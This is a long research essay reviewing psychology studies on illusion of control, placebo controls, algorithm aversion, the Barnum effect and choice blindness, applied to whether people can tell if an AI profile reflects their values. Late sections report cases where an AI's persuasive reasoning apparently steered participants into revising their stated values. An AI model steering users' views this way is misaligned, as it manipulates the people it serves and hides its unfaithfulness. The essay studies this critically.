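Someone who corrects an assistant's profile may feel in charge of the assistant. Psychologists call it an illusion of control when people think they can influence something they can't. The classic evidence comes from lottery experiments that Ellen Langer published in 1975. People who had chosen their own ticket were more reluctant to sell or exchange it than people who had been given one, and many psychologists concluded that choosing a ticket makes people feel more likely to win. If that is right, writing an AI's instructions might make people expect it to follow their values even when the instructions have no effect.

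### Choosing a lottery ticket

By 2021 more than 5,000 works had cited Langer's paper, and textbooks presented its conclusion as fact. But Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, point out that reluctance to sell a ticket doesn't show what someone thinks of its chances. Langer's tickets had different football players, letters or symbols on them, so people may have kept the ones they chose because they liked what was on them. They may also have worried that they would regret giving up a ticket they had picked if it then won.

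Klusowski and colleagues still expected to confirm the illusion. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people in total, in which some participants chose among equally good options and others received one at random. In a lottery with 794 participants, those who chose their numbers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and the others rated theirs at 5.45. In another lottery, people could bet any part of a 50-cent bonus, and both groups bet an average of 21 cents. The results were similar when the odds were hidden. When the options were chocolates that looked the same but might have different flavours, people who picked one didn't expect to enjoy it more than people who were given one.

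To check whether these measures were too crude to detect an effect, the next two experiments included choices that could improve the outcome. When every number had a 35 percent chance of winning, people who chose their number and people who didn't both bet 18 cents. When the chances ranged from 10 to 60 percent and people could see each number's chance, those who chose bet 25 cents and the others 20 cents. Choosing a chocolate also made people expect to enjoy it more when the chocolates had labels. Someone who writes instructions for an AI is usually like a person choosing a labelled chocolate, because they know what they like and the instructions have some effect. A rise in their confidence would then have a real basis, although it could still be too large.

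Only after 11 failures did Klusowski and colleagues ask people for the percentage chance that they would win. In four experiments, participants picked or received one of several identical boxes, one of which would win a prize. This time the choosers did give their box a better chance, by about 2 to 3.5 percentage points. Klusowski and colleagues think this happened because a few people had a favourite box from the start. Suppose there are $n$ boxes, and a share $s$ of people believe that one of them has a chance $p$ of winning, which is higher than $1/n$. If allowed to choose, they take that box. If they receive a box at random, they usually get a different one. The average estimate is therefore higher among choosers by

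$$s\left(p - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Suppose one of three boxes wins, and one person in five is convinced that the middle one has a 50 percent chance, while everyone else thinks the three are equally likely. If the people who favor the middle box pick it when they can, people who choose their box will be 3.3 percentage points more confident on average than people given one at random, even though choosing has changed nobody's mind.

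The last two experiments tested this explanation by asking some people for their estimates before anyone had a box. The experimenters had said that all three boxes were equally likely to win, but 33 percent of these people in one experiment and 26 percent in the other disagreed. The average estimate for people's favourite box was no higher after choosing, as it should have been if choosing creates an illusion. It was 39.9 percent before choosing and 38.4 percent afterwards in one experiment, and 38.0 and 37.3 percent in the other.

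I would not extend this result to every kind of participation, because Klusowski and colleagues tested only choice. They say that active involvement might still create an illusion of control.

 
Writing and correcting a profile is far more active than clicking on a box.

Choosing can also make people overconfident without giving them any illusion of control. Klusowski and colleagues cite work by Jordan Tong, Daniel Feiler and Anastasia Ivantsova (2018), who found that people are too optimistic about the options they choose because they tend to choose the ones they already overrate. Suppose an assistant offers a man two drafts of his profile, and its fidelity would be 60 percent with either. He independently guesses the fidelity of each at 50 or 70 percent, with equal probability, and takes the draft he rates higher. He rates his chosen draft at 70 percent unless he underrated both, so his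 average confidence is 65 percent ($0.75 \times 70 + 0.25 \times 50$). Someone who received a draft at random would average 60 percent. The 5 points of overconfidence come entirely from picking the draft with the higher rating.

### Settings that do nothing

A placebo control is a setting that appears to change a system but lacks its stated effect. Some buttons at pedestrian crossings and in lifts are placebos. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) mentions a more serious case. Facebook let users restrict their data to "Friends Only" but still shared it with outside apps their friends used. A lawsuit and a \$5 billion settlement followed.

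In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts in their social media feed were, but one version put the posts in random order. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. According to Hsu and colleagues, the placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

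When the feed wasn't what people expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the slider was random. This may matter more for AI profiles than the rise in satisfaction. Someone who blames a bad reply on their own wording will probably rewrite their instructions and keep believing that the assistant follows them.

Hsu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 762 American adults, who browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. They wanted to know why a useless slider would please people, and designed the experiment so that its results could distinguish between four possible explanations.

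| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations: people see the improvement they expect | People who use a slider feel more in control and therefore more satisfied | Supported, but the effect was small |
| Clicking: people have learned to associate clicking with satisfaction | A button that only swaps the first two threads also raises satisfaction | No meaningful effect |
| Sovereignty: people like having the option | People who leave the slider alone are more satisfied too | No meaningful effect |
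| Randomness: a shuffled feed is more interesting | People prefer a shuffled feed even without a slider | No meaningful effect |

Satisfaction differed most between people with a working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no slider, but only by about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. The difference was small partly because only about 30 percent of the people who had a slider used it. Among those who did, the placebo slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8 to 12 percent, and satisfaction rose by a similarly modest amount.

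A follow-up with 123 Twitter users browsing their own feeds also found little or no overall gain in satisfaction. People who had a slider but didn't touch it tended to feel more in control, yet they weren't more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suggest that participants took "in control" to mean either being able to change the feed or having successfully changed it. A questionnaire about an AI could have the same ambiguity, since a user can feel free to rewrite the instructions without believing that the last rewrite worked.

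The support for the expectations explanation is indirect. Hsu and colleagues deliberately didn't ask people what they expected, because asking can change expectations. People also chose whether to use the slider, and those who used it may have differed from the rest in ways that the statistical adjustments didn't account for.

The earlier slider may have had a larger effect because it was useful. Vaccaro and colleagues showed ten posts at a time, so moving even the random slider brought up new ones, while participants in the later experiment could keep scrolling. If so, some of the original "placebo effect" was a reasonable response to seeing more posts.

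Both sliders changed the feed immediately, but someone who edits an AI's profile may wait days for a case in which the edit matters, and may never learn whether it made a difference. Expectations can then have more influence on what people think they see, but people also don't get the visible response that might persuade them they are in control.

### Forecasts that people can adjust

Slight but real control has a much clearer effect on whether people use an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked 288 people to predict how well 20 high-school students had done on a maths test, with a bonus for accurate predictions. Participants could use a statistical model's forecasts, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the forecasts unchanged, 32 percent chose to use the model, compared with 76 percent when they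 could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected whether people chose to use a model. In an online experiment with 816 people, 47 percent chose to use the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71 percent when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71 percent for 5, and 68 percent for 2. Most people also made smaller adjustments than the rules allowed. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecast but weren't particularly interested in having more.

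People who could adjust the model made better forecasts, mainly because more of them used it. In a later experiment, those who chose to forecast alone missed by an average of 24.5 percentiles, compared with 18.2 for those who left everything to the model and 17.9 for those who adjusted it slightly.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found much the same when 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. Of those who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9 percent chose to use the model, compared with 51.1 percent of those who would have to use its forecasts unchanged. Another group was not given this choice, because everyone in it saw the forecasts and could change them freely.

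Bohlen and colleagues also showed about half the participants graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the forecasts. This made no significant difference to whether people chose the model (63.9 percent with the graphs, 60.2 percent without). People who saw the graphs made slightly smaller errors, but that could have been chance, and the researchers estimate that a reliable test of an effect this small would need about 1,300 participants. Reading how a system works may therefore do less to persuade people to use it than being able to change what it produces. But participants saw the graphs only once, before they started, and the researchers didn't check whether they had understood them.

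More willingness to use an algorithm doesn't have to mean more confidence in it. Suppose a man thinks his assistant gets 60 percent of replies right. A good reply saves him 5 minutes, and a bad one costs him 20 minutes of apologies. If the replies go out unchecked, he loses 5 minutes per email on average:

$$0.6 \times 5 - 0.4 \times 20 = -5$$

If he can correct a bad reply in 2 minutes before it goes out, he gains 2.2 minutes per email, leaving aside the time it takes to read them:

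$$0.6 \times 5 - 0.4 \times 2 = 2.2$$

He should refuse the first arrangement and accept the second, with exactly the same confidence in both.

This reasoning doesn't fully explain the forecasting results. Being allowed to adjust a forecast by 2 percentiles gives little protection against a model that misses by 17.5, yet it increased use of the model almost as much as being allowed to adjust it by 10. People seem to value having some say for its own sake, as did the students who thought a decision was fairer after they spoke, even though they spoke too late to affect it.

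In these experiments the extra use was good because the model was better than the people. The same willingness to use the assistant would be harmful if it judged its owner's wishes badly and the owner couldn't correct its mistakes in time. Hsu and colleagues cite an experiment by Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein (2013), in which people with finer control over how they shared their information shared more of it.

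### A say in how the system is built

In Thibaut and Walker's terms, changing a forecast is outcome control, while specifying an AI's values is mostly process control. In a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) compared the two kinds of control by letting some participants change a model's predictions, others choose its training algorithm, and others change the input factors it used.

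Choosing the training algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but changing the inputs did not. The results for changing predictions only partly confirmed the earlier findings. People who could control both the process (the algorithm or inputs) and the outcome (the predictions) were no more willing to use the model than people who could control only one of them.

The result for inputs is the most relevant to value elicitation, because telling an assistant to consider whether a request comes from family is much like telling a forecasting model which factors to consider. Changing the inputs is also how people are most likely to contribute something they know, since few members of the public can judge which training algorithm is best. If people used a model more because they had improved it, changing the inputs should matter at least as much as choosing the algorithm. Perhaps choosing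 an algorithm feels like a bigger decision, or perhaps people who removed an input worried that the model now had less information. The inputs were also facts used to make a prediction, and people might feel differently about inputs that expressed their values.

An earlier workshop version, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, reports that involving users does not always make them rely more on a model. It also discusses how hard it is to replicate such experiments with online workers, whom the researchers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific.

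The original experiments show some reasons why replication might be hard. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, 32 percent of people in the laboratory and 47 percent online were willing to use a model they couldn't change. In Bohlen and colleagues' experiment, 51 percent were. When more people accept the model to begin with, control can remove less reluctance. Many online participants also drop out. In one of Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, 1,040 people finished their forecasts and 297 quit. If people who disliked their assigned procedure were more likely to leave, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

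Two kinds of control worked no better than one, which is consistent with the finding that 2 percentiles of adjustment worked about as well as 10. A developer that only wanted people to use its AI might therefore get most of the benefit by giving them very little say. It would have little commercial reason to give them more, even if doing so would make the AI more faithful.

### What control does to believed accuracy

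There is good evidence that people use an algorithm more when they have slight control over it. They are also more satisfied with a procedure they can adjust, but a control that does nothing adds little satisfaction. It is less clear whether control changes how accurate people think a system is.

Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to estimate the model's average error and rate their confidence in it. In the three experiments where people decided at the outset whether to use the model, the researchers found no interesting differences between the groups on these measures. In one of these experiments, letting people adjust the forecasts more than doubled use of the model but apparently did little to change how accurate they thought it was. This suggests that reliance on a model shouldn't be treated as a measure of confidence in it.

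Their final experiment, with 818 people, gave a different result. Participants first made ten forecasts using a method the experimenters assigned. Some had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, some could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and some could change them freely. Those who could make changes were clearly more satisfied with their method but only slightly more confident that it had performed well, and the difference in confidence could have been due to chance.

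Then everyone learned how large their errors had been. People who had used the model unchanged became less satisfied and less confident. Those who had been able to adjust it did not, although their forecasts had been no better. So control did little to raise confidence at first, but it kept confidence from falling after people learned of their errors.

Some of this has a reasonable explanation. When a forecast that someone has adjusted turns out wrong, the mistake could be theirs or the model's, so the error is weaker evidence against the model. But the same ambiguity could keep a user loyal to a poor assistant for a long time, especially if the user readily takes the blame, as many of Vaccaro and colleagues' participants did.

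After a second round of forecasts, people who had adjusted the model in the first round had more confidence in its forecasts than in their own, while those who had not been allowed to adjust it had more confidence in their own. People who had adjusted the model were also more willing to use it unchanged in the second round, with 30 percent choosing to do so, against 12 percent of the others. The model forecast better than people did alone, so control made their beliefs more accurate, but it would have made them less accurate if the model had been worse than they thought.

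Real control over an AI's behaviour can also improve people's opinion of how well it works. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 people played a game in which they earned a bonus for each dish they delivered with an AI partner. Each person played with a partner whose settings they could change, one with fixed settings, and one whose settings they couldn't see. They judged the partner they could control more predictable and more effective. It was surely more predictable to them, because they had set its behaviour themselves. It may also have been more effective, if they chose settings that suited the way they played.

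People can also believe that a system is accurate when it responds at random, even if they have no setting to adjust. Hsu and colleagues describe an "emotion meter" for writing that worked randomly but that people rated as accurate. An owner might similarly overrate a preference agent that gave plausible answers, whether or not they had helped to specify it.

A more recent experiment, *Shorter and Simpler* (2025), measured how credible people found a chatbot. In it, 194 people used Google's Gemini to read about four health topics. Some could change the responses, for example by making them shorter or longer, some had to, and the rest couldn't. Customising made people feel more in control, and those who felt more in control were more satisfied with the responses and thought the source more credible. Making an answer shorter doesn't make it more accurate, so this could be a small case of inflated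 trust. But the experimenters assigned people to customise, not to feel in control, and people who already trusted Gemini may have been more likely to say they felt in control of it.

Customising also made people more inclined to check the facts, through the same feeling of control. If they did check more, they could have been more confident and still made fewer mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 answers out of 100 wrong, and checking always reveals the error. Someone who checks 20 answers will accept about 8 wrong ones, and someone who checks 40 will accept about 6, even if the second person has more confidence in the chatbot. However, the experiment measured only intentions, and it is easier to check a health fact than to check whether an assistant has understood what its user cares about.

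## Can people tell whether an AI shares their values?

The obvious way to check an AI's description of someone is to show it to them and ask whether it fits. Forer called this kind of check "personal validation" and tried it on his own psychology students (*The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, 1949).

### One sketch for 39 people

The 39 students filled in a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions. A week later each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself". Most came from an astrology book sold at a newsstand. The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect), and 34 of them gave it a 4 or a 5. On average they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements as true.

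The students were probably right about most of the statements, including the 38 who said they tended to be self-critical. But they wrongly concluded that the questionnaire had revealed something about them. All but one rated the questionnaire 4 or 5, including a student who accepted only five statements. Sixteen called the sketch perfect, but only two students in the class marked every statement as true when they went through it line by line. Forer concluded that overall ratings mislead people more than checking each statement does.

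An AI can produce the same error by restating someone's values in general terms. "Family matters a great deal to you, but you also need time to yourself" would fit the man with the email assistant and most other people. Forer pointed out that people differ less in which traits they have than in how strong each trait is, and the same is true of values. Almost everyone values both family and independence. Whether the man's mother can stay for a month depends on which matters more to him in that case, and the sentence leaves that out. He may still recognise himself in it and infer that the assistant will decide as he would, much as the students trusted the questionnaire because they liked the sketch.

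Later research gave reasons for both more and less concern. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, reviewed dozens of studies and found that people accept a general personality sketch more readily when it flatters them, and usually also when they are told it was written specifically for them. An AI's profile of its user tends to be both flattering and presented as personal. But Dickson and Kelly object to calling people gullible, arguing that they accept these statements because the statements are true. People can often spot specific false statements about themselves, and they can tell that a sketch is general if asked. In one experiment, students rated a general sketch as more accurate than one based on their real test results, but also as less individual. Someone asked only whether a profile is accurate might therefore rate it highly while knowing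 that it would also fit many other people.

### What people recognised in an AI's version of them

Yun and colleagues ran a check of this kind in a study where people texted a chatbot for a month. It was part of the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit, a set of exercises for finding out how people react when an AI infers their values. An AI answered five questions as if it were the participant, with separate versions based on the participant's chats, their scores on a values questionnaire, the opposite of their values, and randomly chosen values. Participants rated how much each answer was like them, from 1 to 6, without knowing which version it was.

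Participants could easily tell their own values from the opposite ones. On questions they had written, they rated the answers based on their chats 4.83 on average and the opposite answers 2.27. But answers based on random values got 3.70, about 70 percent of the way from the bottom of the scale to 4.83. Some participants explained that these answers were "nice" or general enough to cover any values. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings also mixed the content of the answers with their style. The AI that had read the chats could copy a participant's phrasing, which may explain some of its higher score.

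The 13 participants who left convinced that AI can understand human values (only seven thought it can have them) were judging AI in general. We can still ask how much it had learned about these particular people. Its answers to the values questionnaire were usually within one point of theirs, but an AI that gave everyone the typical answer would often be that close too. Yun and colleagues therefore also report a measure that corrects for chance, called weighted kappa:

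$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Each disagreement counts as the square of its size in points, and the level expected by chance depends on how often the people and the AI used each rating. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Value | Within one point | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
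| Forming one's own ideas | 75% | 0.01 |
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
| Wealth | 49% | 0.11 |

On forming one's own ideas, the AI's answers were close to participants' answers three times out of four, but it had learned almost nothing about which participants cared about this more than others. Presumably most participants rated it highly and so did the AI, in which case its answers would fit almost anyone, like a line from Forer's sketch. On humility, the AI was close less often but much better at telling participants apart. The questionnaire partly explains why the AI did worst at telling them apart on forming ideas, because participants' own three answers on that subject were not very consistent with one another, which left the AI little to predict.

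Averaged by value, the AI's scores correlated moderately with people's own (about 0.58). That is a fair reason to think AI can learn something about a person's values from casual chat, so the 13 weren't being foolish, but it doesn't justify letting the AI make decisions for them. We can't tell whether they were good judges, because Yun and colleagues report agreement for each value rather than for each person, so we don't know whether the people who left convinced were those whose AI had done best.

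The best evidence that people can tell whether an AI shares their values comes from the blind comparison, in which most of the 20 participants preferred the chart based on their own answers. If they had all been guessing, 15 or more would have preferred it only about 2 percent of the time. But participants saw both charts, while an ordinary user sees only the AI's version. They may also have remembered some of their answers.

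### Defending answers they never gave

People can fail to notice that someone has changed their answer when they don't have the original to look at. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the first experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the switches at the time.

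*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested whether people notice when their stated moral views are reversed. It asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some people got general principles and others got current controversies, such as whether governments should be able to monitor email to fight crime. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When people turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now appeared to support it strongly.

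The experimenter then asked people to read out three of their answers, two of which had been reversed, and explain them. People corrected about 47 percent of the reversed answers, nearly always assuming that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69 percent accepted at least one reversal, and 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of the view they had given a few minutes earlier. Even when their original answer was at one end of the scale, people failed to notice almost a third of the reversals. Those who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing than anyone else, so a user can't assume that firm convictions will protect them from the same mistake.

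Political answers gave similar results, though more people changed their voting intentions in Sweden than in Argentina. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers to put them in the opposing political camp. People noticed no more than 22 percent of the changes, and some changed how they intended to vote. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, also altered people's answers before a presidential election in Argentina. The 56 people they met in the street noticed 40 percent of the changes, and nobody switched candidates. In an online version that 3,106 people finished, participants left 55 percent of the altered answers uncorrected, but they were hardly more likely to change their vote than a group whose answers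 had not been altered (5 percent against 3.9). They were also less confident in the altered answers, even those they didn't correct, so some may have sensed a problem that they didn't report.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used the task closest to specifying an AI's values. Fifty online workers compared pairs of chatbot answers, picked the better one and explained their choice, as people do when they rate answers to train a model. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. They objected in only 9 percent of cases. One person picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, as "specific and accurate". People would probably notice more of the switches if the answers were about their own lives, because the text in the study was unfamiliar and they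 had little reason to care about it. Forty percent of participants showed some sign of awareness, and several described the switch afterwards although they had never objected to it.

For someone checking an AI's profile of them, the conditions matter more than the exact rates. Fell's participants saw their own answer beside the agent's, which makes a mismatch hard to miss. A user who reads a summary of their values three months after the conversations it was based on has nothing to compare it with. If the summary lists an opinion they never held, they may accept it and even think of reasons for it. People in the experiments had good reason to trust what looked like a record of their own answers, and they would probably be more skeptical of something labelled as an AI's guess. But the participant who told Yun and colleagues that he didn't really think about his country's security was reading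 an AI's guess.

### Agreeing with an AI's reasons

People also judge an AI by whether it seems to agree with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people spent a few minutes discussing a controversial topic with an AI that argued for a randomly assigned position. Those whose AI shared their opinion found it more trustworthy and more competent. Agreement on one topic is weak evidence of agreement on others, but it has no obvious bearing on competence.

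Agreement can also be about different things. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated an adviser's decisions from its reasons. They measured 121 people's values with a questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each of which set two values against each other. In one, the choice was between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers responded to each dilemma. For someone who put caring for others above achievement, they argued as follows:

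| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shares decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows you care |
| Shares only the decision | Go to the party | It shows competence and helps your reputation |
| Shares only the reasons | Stay at home | Caring also means not overextending yourself |

Each adviser kept to its own pattern of agreement with participants in all eight dilemmas. When participants chose whom they would ask about a similar problem, they most often picked the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision (40 percent of choices). The adviser that shared both their reasons and their decision got 31 percent, and the one that shared only their decision got 29 percent.

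Park and colleagues suggest that people like to hear an alternative from someone who cares about the same things, which would be a sensible way to use an adviser. Another possible explanation is that the "opposite" decision was sometimes the one the participant preferred. The researchers inferred what participants would do in each dilemma from the questionnaire and never asked them directly. A person who ranks caring slightly above achievement might still stay at home the night before a big presentation.

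Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing what the advisers would say. They no longer preferred the adviser that shared only their reasons, and none of the three was clearly ahead. Participants also refused to use any of them more often as the AI's role grew. They refused in 12 percent of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27 percent when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38 percent when it would act for them. Consulting and acting involved the same six situations, so the 26-point rise between them is a fair comparison, but the drafting tasks were different. People whose values were more lopsided refused more often to consult an adviser or have it draft a message.

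The refusals are reassuring, since they suggest that people don't hand over their decisions just because they like how an AI reasons. The other 62 percent of choices, in which participants let an adviser act, are less reassuring. Participants chose among the three advisers almost equally, so about a third of the time they picked the one that had gone against their measured values in every dilemma they had seen. The choices were all hypothetical, and people might be more careful if an AI were really going to answer an apology or turn down a job applicant for them.

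An AI's reasons are weak evidence about its decisions because the same value can usually support either side. The assistant could tell the man's sister that family comes first, so of course their mother can stay. It could also say that family comes first, so their mother should be with someone who is at home all day. The man might approve of the reasoning in both replies but want to send only one. Such arguments can still be clear. Park and colleagues kept only replies for which independent readers could identify both the recommendation and the value behind it at least 85 percent of the time.

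Some invented numbers show how little he learns from the reasons. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that his assistant is faithful or poor. A faithful one gives reasons he likes 95 percent of the time, and a poor one, which has read the same profile, does so 80 percent of the time. After seeing reasons he likes, he should put the chance that it is faithful at

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.80} \approx 54\%$$

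If a faithful assistant makes the decision he would have made 90 percent of the time, and a poor one does so 60 percent of the time, a single matching decision would raise the chance that he has a faithful assistant to 60 percent. One matching decision is weak evidence, as is one explanation that mentions his family, but he can count decisions, and each new one adds evidence. Ten more explanations that mention his family would add very little, because an assistant that has his profile will probably keep mentioning them.

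People's accounts of their own reasons may also be unreliable. Wu describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and they talked about differences between the stockings instead. If people can be this wrong about why they chose something, an AI whose reasons match theirs may match only their explanation and not what led them to choose.

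### Learning something or being steered

All these tests assume that a person already has an answer for the AI to match. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported experiments that make this doubtful. They offered people a bet with a good chance of a small prize and another with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, so their apparent preference depended on how the experimenters asked. Lichtenstein, Slovic and others later argued that people partly construct their preferences while answering, rather than recalling them. Wu applies the idea to the ratings that developers use to train AI.

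Values seem at least as open to this as bets. The man will say no if his sister asks whether he would turn their mother away, but he may answer "three" on a questionnaire about how many nights he is happy to have a guest. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg are reluctant to conclude either that their participants had no real attitudes or that the survey failed to measure them. They suggest that some of the switching reflects flexibility. A person who can see the case for the other side on a question as hard as the ethics of a war may be thinking well.

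Someone who adopts an AI's answer in place of their own may have learned something. Two participants in the study by Yun and colleagues realised from the AI's explanations that they had misread survey questions. They could say what their mistake was, and it would still have been a mistake if the AI had never pointed it out. Fell's participant who dropped his objection to automated control of his appliances could also say what distinction he had missed.

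Or the AI may have steered them, as it apparently did the participant who stopped claiming to care about national security. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same interviews and describes people who revised their understanding of themselves on the spot because the AI's reasoning was so persuasive. Several noticed this happening. A steered person can be happy with the result, and the AI will then appear faithful because the person has moved toward its view.

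A new view that lasts may still be the result of steering. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) found that false feedback about people's own earlier answers could change their attitudes beyond the experiment, perhaps permanently. *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) adds that making up reasons for the false answer seems to play an important part in the change. If so, an interviewer who asks a participant to explain why the agent's answer is a good one may be helping to fix it in the participant's mind. The change isn't inevitable, as the Argentine voters showed, and *Depolarizing American voters* claims only that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates "at least momentarily".

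A harder test is to give people a counter-argument after they change their minds. Those who changed their minds because they had misread a question will not change back when they hear a good speech for the other side, but those who were persuaded only by how well the AI made its case may do so if the other side is argued equally well. Stubborn people will pass this test however they came to their view, so the researcher also needs to vary what the AI tells them.

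Suppose researchers recruit people with no settled opinion on automated control of appliances and record what they think and how sure they are. Each person then gets an answer from an agent built on their profile. For half of them, chosen at random, the agent supports automated control, and for the other half it opposes it, with equally good arguments in terms of the person's own values. A month later everyone hears the best case for the side their agent didn't take, and decides again. The amount of steering that remains is

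$$S = P(\text{support} \mid \text{agent in favour}) - P(\text{support} \mid \text{agent against})$$

If 65 percent of the first group end up in favour and 35 percent of the second, 30 points of support depend on which answer the agent gave. If support rises from 40 to 60 percent in both groups, opinion has shifted regardless of what the agent told people, and learning is the better explanation. If support is still 40 percent in both, the agents made no lasting difference. It would also help to ask people again how sure they are, since the Argentine participants were less sure of altered answers that they had not corrected.

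This would measure steering across a group but could not show whether any one person had learned something or given in. The man with the email assistant could run a rough version on himself. Before accepting either reply to his sister as his own, he could ask the assistant to argue for the opposite one in terms of the same values. If he agrees with both, he hasn't yet formed a view that the assistant could have got right.

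## Does what people specify govern the AI's behaviour in new cases?

Suppose the man has made up his mind about his mother's visit. Whether the assistant's reply matches his view depends partly on his profile and partly on what the model would have written without one. His work on the profile justifies more confidence only as far as it improves that match. Researchers have measured how much the match improves when people describe themselves to an AI.

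### From a stated value to a reply

The simplest way to have the profile influence the AI's behaviour is to include it in the prompt. When his sister's email arrives, the software joins the developer's instructions, the profile and the email into one long text, and the model generates a reply to fit it. No rule makes the reply depend on any particular line. The line "Gives readily to family and seldom to organisations" is about money, and the model may or may not apply it to his sister's request to stay in the spare room for a month.

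Stored memory adds a step, because a program often has to select which notes go into the prompt. If the program saved a note in March that house guests exhaust the man, but doesn't select it in September, the note has no effect on the AI's response.

In training, by contrast, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers to a set of examples fit the stated values. The prompt then doesn't need to mention those values. But nobody can tell from the numbers how the model will apply a value to a new case, so the developer has to test it.

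On every route, the model's defaults (how it behaves when nobody has specified anything) determine whatever the specification leaves open. They can also override a clear specification if the model gives it too little weight or a developer's rule ranks above it.

### What a two-hour interview buys

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of agents built from interviews. The researchers first released it as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* and have since rerun the test with a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 American adults about their lives and their views on society. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, filled in a personality questionnaire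 and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. For each participant, a model given their interview transcript answered the same questions. The researchers dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

People gave the same answer both times to 79.5 percent of the survey questions. It seems unfair to blame an agent for missing answers that people don't stick to themselves, so researchers often divide by self-consistency:

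$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{agent's agreement with the person}}{\text{person's agreement with their own earlier answers}}$$

If an agent agrees with someone 60 percent of the time, and that person agrees with themselves 80 percent of the time, the agent scores $0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75$.

The best-known result of the 2024 version is that agents reproduced people's survey answers with 85 percent accuracy. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure is relative to how consistently people reproduced their own answers. Agents that knew only people's demographics scored about 70 percent. Someone who expects the agent to get 85 of the next hundred answers right is overconfident, because people's self-consistency was near 80 percent and the agent would therefore get about 68 right.

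Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten. Two of her answers will match 82 percent of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), but an agent that always gave her usual answer would match her 90 percent of the time and score 1.10 ($0.90/0.82$). Normalised accuracy is a reasonable way to judge a model's performance with unpredictable people. But confidence is a forecast of actual decisions, so it should be compared with raw accuracy.

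The 2026 rerun reports raw figures and includes a useful baseline, an imaginary agent that gives everybody the most common answer. If $F$ is an agent's agreement with people, $B$ is the baseline's agreement with people and $S$ is people's agreement with themselves, then $(F-B)/(S-B)$ is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the agent achieves. The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages.

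| Source of the answers | Raw agreement | Normalised | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.75 | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
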